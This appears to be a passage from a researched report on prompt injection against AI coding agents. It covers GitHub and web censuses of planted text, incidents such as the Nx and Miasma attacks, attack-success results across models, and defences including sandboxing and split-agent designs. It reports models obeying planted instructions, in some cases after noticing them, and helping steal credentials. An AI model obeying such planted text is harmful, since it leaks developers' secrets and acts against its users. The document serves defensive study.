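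Nearly all of it had nothing to do with AI. Two language models, one after the other, reduced the 4.9 million items to 13,141. In 60% of those, the hidden text came entirely from the project's own template, a form that GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed that 2,281 contained text addressed to AI:

| Use | Items | Share | Example |
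|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims a task so that others leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A team asks its AI reviewer to write in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | 15% | A project reserves part of a form for a person to fill in |
| Attack | 43 | 2% | An outsider tries to make an agent reveal a token |

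That is one attack in about 3.3 million items, under the definition that depends on whose interests the text harms. The second model had labeled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but the review by hand confirmed only 32 of those and found 11 more among items the model had put in a milder category. Without the review, the count would have been almost 24 times as high.

Nakibly and Babo both work at Radware, a security company. Such a company has more to gain from an alarming number, which makes this small number more believable.

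Attackers tried to steal credentials or other secrets from the agent in 19 of the attacks. In another 16 they tried to use the agent for a side job, and in 8 they tried to manipulate its decision, for example to get an issue past an automated check. One of the side jobs involved a small Discord game whose owner let a coding agent build features that players suggested. A player hid a request for a million points in a suggestion.

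Eleven of the side jobs came from one account, which posted the same issue in eleven of its own repositories on one day. Any agent that took up the issue was supposed to promote the account's projects first. Because these eleven skew the totals somewhat, the following figures exclude them. Of the other 32 attacks, 24 (75%) were aimed at an agent that the project itself ran, usually one that sorted new issues. Nineteen (59%) were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, so their writers had studied the project's workflow.

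Some of these people may have been researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack worked, and several targeted projects that pay rewards for reported flaws. Few of the accounts were disposable, and those that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years. Nakibly and Babo excluded only 11 items as harmless, declared tests. They counted the doubtful cases as attacks because a real attacker could use the same services.

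When the researchers checked again on November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged, one had been edited, and eight were gone. The account that posted the eleven identical issues had removed seven of those eight itself. Only one of the attacked projects had deleted the text. Others had closed the issue, which marks it as finished but leaves the text where agents can still read it.

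The rate of hidden text for AI in new issues and pull requests rose from 7.0 per million in June to 15.4 in September, mostly because more projects were using it to coordinate their own agents. Attacks did not show a similar increase. Excluding the eleven identical issues, there were 4 in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September, while GitHub's monthly volume grew by 55%.

Forty-seven of the harmless notes, in 10 projects, recorded an approval or a skipped check, so they could become a problem if outsiders imitate them. Nakibly and Babo found no attack that copied a real note, but they didn't test whether the software reading the notes checks who wrote them.

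### Would the 43 attacks have worked?

The census covers what people posted but not what happened afterward. To estimate whether the attacks could have succeeded, Nakibly and Babo tested each attack on five models acting as the targeted agent. The models could call tools to run commands, read files, add labels and post comments, but the tools were dummies that only recorded each call. The researchers ran each item again without its hidden text, and counted an action as compliance only if the model took it with the text and not without it.

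Four of the five models never complied. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, complied with 8 of the 43 attacks (19%), seven fully and one in part. It was the smallest and fastest of the five, which makes it a natural choice for an agent that has to run on every new issue. Seven of the eight successful attacks were against agents with that job, including both attacks on the repository for OpenAI's Codex. Attempts to forge decisions succeeded more often (4 of 8) than attempts at theft (4 of 19).

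The models sometimes resisted the attacks but didn't do the work. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned none for 16. That might be enough for an attacker who only wanted to stop a project's issues from being sorted.

Each model gave one response to each attack, so the test couldn't show what would happen over several steps. The models' instructions also only approximated those used by the real projects. By the formula applied to GitInject earlier, no successes in 43 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%, and that assumes future attackers would write similar text. The replay makes it likely that some of these attacks would have worked on a project using a small model, but whether any did is unknown.

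### What the census leaves out

Nakibly and Babo counted only text that people can't see on the page, because software can detect hidden text whatever its wording, while a visible instruction looks much like the rest of a bug report. They had also searched a month of GitHub activity for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection, but 116 of the 123 candidates that remained after filtering were false alarms. Some were ordinary English that happened to match, and many came from people discussing prompt injection or testing defenses against it.

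With this choice, the census would have missed the Cline incident, which was probably the most damaging attack of this kind so far. The planted text suspected in that incident was in the title of an issue, where everybody could see it.

The count also excludes source code, the notes that accompany changes to it, and agent instruction files, because the researchers didn't collect them. This gap is serious because instruction files were the more dangerous route in the GitInject experiments.

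Comments are also badly underrepresented, because the researchers had them only from the archive, which by August 2026 held about 2% of the volume of issues that their own collection recorded. No public count can include private repositories, error trackers or company databases. The figure of 43 is a minimum, and the data do not indicate how much higher the true number is.

### The open web

Coding agents also read web pages, and two groups measured how common planted text was there in April 2026. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injection. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses, and after the researchers checked the matches, 12,075 cases on 9,676 pages remained. Targeted searches of two other services brought the total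 to 15,387 cases.

Nakibly and Babo compare their rate of 16 per million items with a rate of about 13 per million web pages. The web figure is a little too high because it includes cases from the targeted searches. Common Crawl alone gives about 10 per million. The two studies also used different methods, so the safest conclusion is that planted text is similarly rare in both places.

The purpose of the text varies widely. On the web, much of it comes from site owners who object to AI companies collecting their pages. In the full set, 8,894 cases were meant to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work, and 3,096 were meant to detect whether a visitor was a bot (a case could count in more than one group). Only 13 were meant to extract secrets, fewer than one in a thousand. The share was about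 ten times higher on GitHub, probably because agents there often hold credentials worth stealing.

In the web cases, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained planted text.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the texts on 13 models by asking each model to summarize the page, which they supplied in four formats. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small models reading pages as plain text followed it most often, in 8% of trials. In six cases, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway, as Claude Code had done in the tests of poisoned rule files. These rates measure how easily the text distracts a model, but not how often it would cause harm, because a model that only writes summaries has no tools to misuse.

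Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each holding 2 to 3 billion pages, for indirect prompt injections. It used typical phrases to find candidates, had its Gemini model classify them, and then had people review the results. Most were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. Google found a few crude attempts to steal data, and no sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

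Google's most quoted result is that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the number of cases, and a rise from 25 to 33 would mean much less than a rise from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, where other researchers have seen planted text.

### Real events involving coding assistants

Several widely reported incidents appear in discussions of prompt injection because an AI coding tool was involved. In most of them, ordinary code did the essential work:

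| Event | How the attacker got in | Did a planted instruction steer a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | A GitHub token with too many permissions | No, the code failed before reaching the model |
| Nx packages, August 2025 | A flaw in a workflow that used no AI | No, malware gave the models orders directly |
| Miasma worm, June 2026 | Probably stolen tokens | Possibly, through one of five triggers |
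| Web pages with file-deleting text, reported April 2026 | The site's own author wrote the text | No known case |

Amazon Q, a coding assistant, is available as an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an attacker obtained a GitHub token with more access than it needed and used it to add malicious code to the extension's repository. Amazon's release process then included the code in version 1.84.0, which went out to users.

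According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the code was supposed to start Amazon Q's command-line program on the user's computer, but a syntax error stopped it. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) describes the aim as deleting the user's files and cloud resources. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code and released a clean version.

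The attacker contacted the news site 404 Media and, according to BeyondMachines, wanted to expose Amazon's "AI security theater." If so, the incident was a kind of demonstration, carried out on customers who hadn't agreed to it.

Even without the error, a malicious program would have started the assistant and given it a task directly, as the user might, so this would not have been indirect prompt injection. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* groups the incident with the Nx attack as "malware invoking AI", a label that fits both better.

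On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a set of tools for building software with about 6 million weekly installations. According to the Nx team's own account, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), an automated workflow that checked pull request titles ran part of a title as a command. The workflow didn't use a model, so this was a conventional injection flaw, like SQL injection. The attackers used it to obtain a publishing token, and the malicious packages stayed available for four hours.

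When a developer installed one of the malicious packages, it searched the computer for credentials and posted them in a public GitHub repository. It also looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and prompted any it found to search for more files. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* analyzes data from more than a thousand victims, about half of whom had at least one of these assistants installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of its requests, and almost a quarter of those to Gemini failed because its default settings kept it inside the project folder. The assistants helped steal data in less than a quarter of cases.

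The models that complied followed criminals' instructions, so the incident is evidence of what a hijacked assistant may do. But they contributed far less than ordinary code that looked in the obvious places. Their searches led to about 20,000 leaked files containing fewer than 100 different working secrets, while the attack as a whole exposed more than 2,000 such secrets.

The Nx team has since replaced its long-lived token with proof of identity tied to its release process. A person must now approve each release, and pull requests from outsiders cannot start a workflow without approval.

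Miasma is a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It uses stolen credentials to get into more projects. On June 3, 2026, it began adding files to GitHub repositories so that the worm would start when a developer opened the project. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* reports at least 123 affected repositories, including one belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

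The worm set up five ways to start the same program. Four were settings or scripts that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Visual Studio Code and the project's test command run as ordinary code, regardless of how a model interprets them. The fifth was a rule file for Cursor containing a planted instruction for the agent to run the program. Whoever released the worm clearly meant it to do harm, so this instruction counts as an attempted attack. SafeDep reports no case in which Cursor obeyed it. An infected computer wouldn't show that Cursor had obeyed it unless investigators could work out which of the five triggers had started the program.

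Microsoft restored its repositories and notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded the files, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*.

Tenable, a security company, found that a related worm rewrote the configuration files that guide coding assistants on computers it had already infected. The changes to the assistants therefore resulted from the break-in rather than causing it.

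Some people plant destructive instructions in their own material for other people's assistants to find. Google found a number of websites with text telling assistants to delete every file on the user's computer. It thought these instructions were unlikely to work, and judged that most of the people who wrote them were experimenting or playing a prank. That may well be true of their motives, but a developer would still lose the files if an assistant obeyed.

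Attacks by a project's own maintainers on visiting agents seem to be rarer on GitHub. Nakibly and Babo found two different hidden attacks in the README files of the two million most popular repositories, each also present in a renamed copy of the repository. One was meant to make agents buy a cryptocurrency, and the other told them to carry out a long series of downloads and computations without asking the user. They found none in a further 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories.

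### Is the threat overstated?

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. Google's scan, one of the two reports behind the article, only modestly supports this claim, since most of what Google found was harmless or crude. The measurements on GitHub and the web both suggest that a developer's agent could read an enormous amount of text before encountering a hidden attack, and that a large current model would probably ignore it.

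The record of actual damage also supports the skeptics. The Nx attackers stole the credentials of more than 1,700 people using an ordinary workflow flaw and ordinary malware. In 2025, running a script was more reliable for criminals than getting a model to follow malicious instructions. Even in the Cline case, the planted instruction is probably the explanation, but this has not been proven.

The lack of confirmed victims is weaker evidence that attacks are rare than it looks, because victims often don't know what has happened to them. After the Nx attack, Wiz contacted more than 50 large organizations whose secrets had been posted publicly, and the vast majority hadn't known they were affected. A company is even less likely to notice an agent quietly sending out a token during a routine task.

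The rate of one in 3.3 million is also a poor guide to the risk for any particular project, because attackers choose their targets. Google's Gemini CLI repository received four hidden attacks between March and August 2026. If a project facing four attacks used a small model, and each attack had an independent 19% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.81⁴, or about 57%. Each attempt costs the attacker almost nothing, and one success may be enough if the agent's credentials give access to software that thousands of people install.

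Khodayari and colleagues conclude that planted text on web pages is "not yet a dominant threat" but common enough to deserve attention, and Nakibly and Babo conclude that attacks on GitHub are neither widespread nor only theoretical. The skeptics are probably right that any one issue or web page poses little risk to most developers. Mira's invoice program, for example, has probably never received a hidden attack. But the skeptics are wrong about well-known projects that let strangers start a privileged agent. The maintainers of Gemini CLI received two hidden attacks on the same day.

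## Getting models to ignore planted instructions

Four of the five models in the GitHub replay ignored every attack. AI companies have been working on this resistance since at least 2024. They train models to give some sources more authority than others. They also mark outside text and run separate programs that look for attacks. In the earlier chain of probabilities, these methods mostly reduce P(followed | read). A detector can also reduce P(read) by removing the planted text before the model receives it.

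### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares the language models of its time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Modern operating systems reserve some powers for their own core code. The paper proposes that models similarly learn to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. The maker's instructions come first, then the user's, then text from tools. Mira's agent should therefore use a bug report's description of the crash but ignore any instruction in it that conflicts with her request.

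Model makers now deliberately train models to ignore planted instructions, according to *When Context Gets Root* (2026). Ordinary training data also strengthens this habit, because its examples nearly always show a model obeying the maker's instructions.

The ranking depends on the labels the harness supplies. Once the harness gives a passage a privileged label, this training makes the model more likely to obey it, whoever wrote it. That probably helps explain why, in the GitInject experiments, the same request often failed in a pull request's description and succeeded in an instruction file. The ranking also helps only when instructions conflict, and a planted instruction that adds a plausible extra step to Mira's task doesn't obviously contradict anything she asked for.

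### Marking outside text

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes ways to make the source of a passage visible in the text itself. In the simplest version, software puts special symbols before and after the outside text, and the model's instructions explain what they mean. A more thorough version replaces every space in the outside text with a special symbol, so the whole passage is marked.

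Google tested a variant on Gemini that inserted a marker into emails at regular intervals. It made attacks less successful and mostly preserved the quality of the model's summaries. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concludes that the markers worked mainly by breaking the planted instruction into unfamiliar tokens, which made the model less likely to treat it as an instruction. The markers were meant to help the model identify the text's source, but that effect apparently mattered less. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify a passage's source mostly by its style.

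The markers roughly doubled the number of tokens in the marked text. Google considered that acceptable because an email is usually a small part of what the model receives. The markers would add far more tokens for a coding agent, since files and tool responses can fill most of the context.

Simple markers at the start and end of untrusted text add almost no overhead, but *PARSE* (2026) notes that they help mainly against obvious injections and give the model no useful signal when planted text resembles the document around it. By October 2026, *RAISED* (2026) was using them as a baseline for a newer training method. Another baseline repeats the user's task after every tool response, which makes the context longer but needs no training.

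### Training on attacks

A developer can also train the model on practice tasks in which some of the tool responses contain planted instructions. Training rewards the model for finishing the user's task and penalizes it for following the planted instructions. Over many such tasks, this adjusts the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to ignore such instructions.

A model may learn to recognize the attacks it trained on without learning to resist new ones, as Wang and colleagues suspected. Companies therefore use other models to keep producing new attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. *RAISED* instead uses self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own answers.

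### Separate detectors

A detector is a program that checks text for planted instructions before the main model acts on it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines marking with a detector called Prompt Shields. Anthropic uses what it calls probes, which inspect tool responses and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. In Claude Code's Auto mode, the probes work alongside the classifier that reviews the agent's actions.

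Anthropic argues that an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier. This is a real advantage because the probes examine what comes in and the classifier examines what the agent is about to do. But both could miss the same attack if the planted text reads like normal documentation and the action looks like a normal part of the job. *PARSE* makes a similar point about Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier, which is good at rejecting openly unsafe text but can't detect planted text that passes for legitimate professional content.

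Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than real ones. The GitHub census found about one hidden attack in 3.3 million items. At that rate, a detector that caught every attack and wrongly flagged only one harmless item in 1,000 would raise roughly 3,300 false alarms for every real attack. Few developers would keep reading the alarms. There would be far fewer false alarms per real attack in a project that attackers had targeted, and a false alarm is less disruptive if the detector only adds a warning instead of stopping the agent.

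### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition that tested models' resistance to planted instructions. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded.

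The organizers built 41 scenarios: 15 with coding agents, 18 with agents using other tools, and 8 with agents operating a computer through its screen. In each one, the agent had already started a harmless task, and the participant controlled one piece of the outside text it would read next. For a coding agent, this might be a code comment, a configuration file or the description of a pull request. The participant might, for example, try to make the agent add a backdoor while fixing a bug. In most scenarios, the attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and didn't mention it in its final reply to the user. A program checked the action, and a model graded the reply.

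Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By type of agent, the rate was 2.51% for coding, 3.13% for computer use and 4.82% for other tools.

The lower rate for coding may be due more to the test than to the coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding scenarios, which came from real sessions, resembled the material that companies use for safety training. Participants also chose where to spend their effort, so the three groups of scenarios didn't receive equally good attacks.

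The percentages overstate the risk in one respect, because participants could read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they needed, advantages a real attacker would rarely have. They also understate it, because an attack usually counted as a failure if the agent did the damage and then mentioned it. Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, but only about a quarter of those also passed the check on its reply. If an agent tells Mira that it has sent her credentials to a stranger, that helps her replace them but doesn't undo the theft.

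More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on hard science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. How a model is trained seems to matter more than its general ability.

The researchers later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while those that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL almost never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who succeeds against the most resistant model may therefore have a text that also works on many of the others.

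### What the makers' own tests report

AI companies publish injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, includes the most detailed results for coding. Gray Swan did the testing with Shade, an automated attacker that it had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then ran Shade on the same scenarios against the newer ones, with 200 attempts at each. These are the results for models that reason before answering:

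| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

The probes cut the success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but an attacker with 200 tries still succeeded in almost half of the scenarios. Sonnet 5 resisted attacks far better than the more capable Fable models, so a developer can't assume that the most expensive model is the hardest to mislead.

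The same card also reports a much lower attack success rate. Gray Swan also tested Fable 5.1 with a fixed set of 1,804 attacks from its competitions, and in coding these succeeded only 0.3% of the time when the attacker had 15 attempts. Both tests used the same model with the probes off. The main difference was that Shade had practiced on the scenarios, while the fixed attacks came from people who had been targeting other models. A safety filter also handed roughly half of the coding runs in the fixed test to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as it would for a customer, so the result describes the product better than it describes Fable 5.1 alone.

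Comparisons over time are even less reliable. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, without extra safeguards, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test published in February 2026. It also reports that a later system card put the success rate of coding attacks on Opus 4.8 at 7.03% per attempt, or 2.09% with safeguards. The attackers and scenarios can change between cards, so these figures don't show that Anthropic's models got worse. For example, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 in Gray Swan's fixed test as 2.0% after 15 attempts. In the September card it was 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

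Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the system card for a successor to Fable 5.1 that came out in November.

OpenAI's figures are averages from its own tests over several kinds of task, so they don't give a rate for coding. In August, indirect attacks on the three versions of GPT-5.6 succeeded in 3.77% (Sol), 3.32% (Terra) and 2.94% (Luna) of attempts, TechRepublic reports. When a user tried to override the rules directly, the rate for Sol was only about 0.05%. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*), so 2.87% succeeded, a modest improvement if the tests were comparable.

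Luna had the best score of the three models on OpenAI's indirect tests, but it was the only model that followed attacks in the GitHub replay. A model's average score on its maker's tests is therefore a weak guide to how it will do in a particular job.

Outside companies provide some evidence about Google's models. On Gray Swan's fixed test, attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash had a 9.2% success rate after 15 attempts, the lowest for any model from a company other than Anthropic. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. These rates combine coding with other tasks. Anthropic published them, and it isn't clear which safeguards the other companies' models had. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims to be the only known benchmark with any successful attacks against the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. That would be good news for Google, but the claim comes from a security company promoting its own test.

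### One percent, a hundred times

Anthropic once reported a 1% success rate against an attacker who combined several known techniques, and PYMNTS describes this as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem. The usual reason for concern is repetition, as in the earlier example of 100 sessions. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and n attempts are independent, then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

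With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the published results show how much difference that makes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates for one, ten and 100 attempts on an earlier Gray Swan test:

| Attempts | Reported success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
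| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The gap is much wider in the Shade results. Nine of the 40 scenarios survived all 200 attempts against Fable 5.1, but if every attempt had an independent 9.26% chance of succeeding, the probability that a given scenario would survive would be about 1 in 275 million.

This is because an average hides large differences between situations. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time on average. Perhaps each attempt has a 1% chance of working on any project, in which case 100 attempts on Mira's project have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Or perhaps the attack always works on one project in 100 and never on the rest, in which case Mira's risk stays at 1% after 100 attempts. The difference matters a great deal to Mira but hardly at all to an attacker who doesn't care which project is compromised, because planting the text in 100 randomly chosen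 projects would produce one success on average in either case.

Other effects raise the risk. Attackers learn from failures, so the fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first, and they can reuse text that has worked. In the competition, successes against each model grew roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Defenders can lower the risk by noticing early failed attempts and blocking the account behind them. The formula includes none of these effects, so 63% is best understood as an illustration of how small risks add up.

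### Is a low rate good enough?

The optimistic case is that training will make the remaining risk small enough to accept. Sonnet 5 resisted 99.7% of attempts by an attacker that had practiced on the test scenarios. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards on. Most real attackers have less information than Gray Swan's, and repeated attempts expose them. Companies also accept comparable risks from people, and they keep using email even though some employees will always fall for fraudulent messages.

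Skeptics reply that a security boundary has to hold whatever the attacker sends, and a model's tendency to ignore planted instructions doesn't. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves a version of this for marking untrusted text. In its setup, an agent could leak a secret after reading an attacker's text. For any marking that keeps different texts distinguishable, some possible model treats the marked text exactly as another model would treat the original, and an agent using that model leaks the secret. The same agent and marking are secure with a model that never obeys marked text. Security therefore depends entirely on an assumption about the model, and the proof provides no way to check whether a real model satisfies it.

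This shows that marking alone can't guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions, though it doesn't show that real models fail often. Testing can't fully guarantee it either, because nobody can try every text an attacker might write. Defenses that looked almost perfect in their first tests have often failed against attackers who adapted to them.

The comparison with employees also has a weakness. People differ, so a fraudulent email that fools one accountant may not fool the next. But every copy of a model has the same parameters, so a text that works on one developer's agent has a good chance of working on many others. The results from the competition suggest that it may even work on models from other companies.

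The acceptable rate depends on the agent's privileges. For an agent with the credential for publishing Mira's program, none of the coding results above is low enough to make training a sufficient defense on its own. The companies don't rely on training alone either. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, lists sandboxing alongside training against injection.

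## Limiting what a misled assistant can do

Because the model may follow a planted instruction, developers can limit in advance what the harness, the computer and the connected services allow it to do. These limits lower P(permitted | read and followed) in the earlier chain of probabilities, and many also reduce the damage from an attack that succeeds.

Installing software from a setup guide is an ordinary task that makes these limits hard to set. Suppose Mira asks her agent to install an unfamiliar charting program by following the project's guide. The steps are to install some packages, run a setup script, create a settings file and run the tests. Strangers wrote these steps, and Mira has asked the agent to carry them out. A rule that outside text must never decide what the agent runs would stop an attacker who had tampered with a step, but it would also stop the installation.

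### Sandboxes for files and the network

A sandbox can limit an agent's access to files, network addresses or both. Anthropic says an agent needs both limits, because a hijacked agent could send out the user's SSH keys if its network access were not limited, or tamper with the system to get network access if its file access were not limited.

With both in place, a malicious setup script can't change Mira's other projects or send her files to an unknown server. It can still do anything inside the project folder. Mira also has to permit the package registry's address for the installation to work, and the registry may host the harmful package. Data can also leak through a permitted address. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows email, where a planted instruction can still get the assistant to send sensitive data in a plausible message.

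*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) compared sandboxes of different strictness. It assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes once the planted text reaches the model, so the results don't depend on the model's own resistance. The agent, running GPT-6.2 Sol, tried 17 office and research tasks, such as managing email and sorting software issues, and 89 terminal tasks from a public benchmark. It tried each task three times, with nobody approving its actions.

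| Sandbox | Office tasks completed | Terminal tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax (allows everything) | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard (protects key files, allows common sites) | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict (read-only files, package registries only) | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |

The standard sandbox imitates settings from Claude Code. Only one attack succeeded against it, three times, by changing an editor's configuration file. The strict sandbox stopped every attack, but it also blocked nearly all the terminal work. Mira's installation would fail there too, because installing a program means writing files.

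### Narrow credentials and read-only access

A file sandbox doesn't limit what an agent can do with a credential on a remote service. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that code written by an agent can use any files, credentials and network connections in its environment. The simplest protection is therefore to keep credentials out of that environment. Mira, for example, doesn't need her publishing token to install a charting program. According to OpenAI, Codex users can also make chosen files unreadable to the agent while still letting it edit the project.

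When a task does need a credential, the credential can be limited to one project or one kind of action and set to expire quickly. This restricts what a thief can do with it and for how long. In the Cline incident, somebody used a stolen token eight days after Cline had removed the vulnerable workflow. A token that expired after an hour would have been useless by then.

Neither property helps when the hijacked agent uses the credential for something it covers. For example, an agent whose token only allows it to label issues can still mislabel all of them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone authorized.

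Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting, altering or publishing anything through that connection. It doesn't prevent the agent from reading private data and sending it out some other way, as Supabase warned about its own read-only mode. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *General AI security for organisations* recommends separating read from write access where possible. Mira could begin by asking a read-only agent to list what the guide would install and run, but someone would still have to run those steps with permission to write.

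### One agent reads, another acts

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter principle, that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Several of the paper's designs achieve this by dividing the work between models.

Willison proposed a basic two-model design in 2023 and returns to it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as "summary 1", and the privileged model can have the software display "summary 1" without receiving its contents.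 An instruction planted in the outside text therefore can't control which tools are used, but it can still make the summary false.

The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for coding has the quarantined model reduce documentation to a formal description of a library's functions, with names of at most, say, 30 characters. This would probably remove a planted instruction, but it would also remove the explanations and examples. A setup guide contains little else, so Mira's agent would have nothing to follow.

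In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the bug reports for 232 repair tasks from real projects. An undefended agent running GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and carried out the attack in 97.0% of cases. When complete separation kept the report's contents from the acting agent, no attack succeeded, but the agent fixed no bugs because it never learned what was wrong.

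Their compromise lets the reading agent pass on a hint of up to 100 characters at each step, after a detector has checked it. This version fixed 62.5% of the bugs with no successful attacks, at about twice the cost. When the researchers designed an attack specifically against it and took control of the reading agent, the acting agent carried out the planted action in 11 of the 232 tasks (4.7%).

Hu and colleagues treated only the bug report as untrusted, so the acting agent in their test could read the whole repository. A setup guide is part of the repository, so the arrangement as tested wouldn't protect Mira from it. Sending the guide through hints would help little, because a step that names the wrong package can be as short as one that names the right package.

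*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system that divides permissions among sub-agents. Before any agent can read a file, a separate model call predicts which files and commands the task will need, using only the user's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary software then fixes these permissions and gives each sub-agent a share of them. For example, one sub-agent makes the repair and another runs the tests. The one that runs the tests can't edit source code, so text planted in the test output can't make it do so.

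They tried this on five small Python projects with one bug each, planting instructions in five kinds of text and using Qwen3.5-Flash throughout:

| Permissions | Planted action carried out | Bugs fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 runs | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| List of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| Limits fitted to the task, the same for every agent | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
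| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference, because the planted instructions were for ordinary project work, such as changing a file. Under CapScope, the model still tried to carry out the planted action in 34 runs, so most of the protection came from the permissions. All three successful attacks came through agent instruction files.

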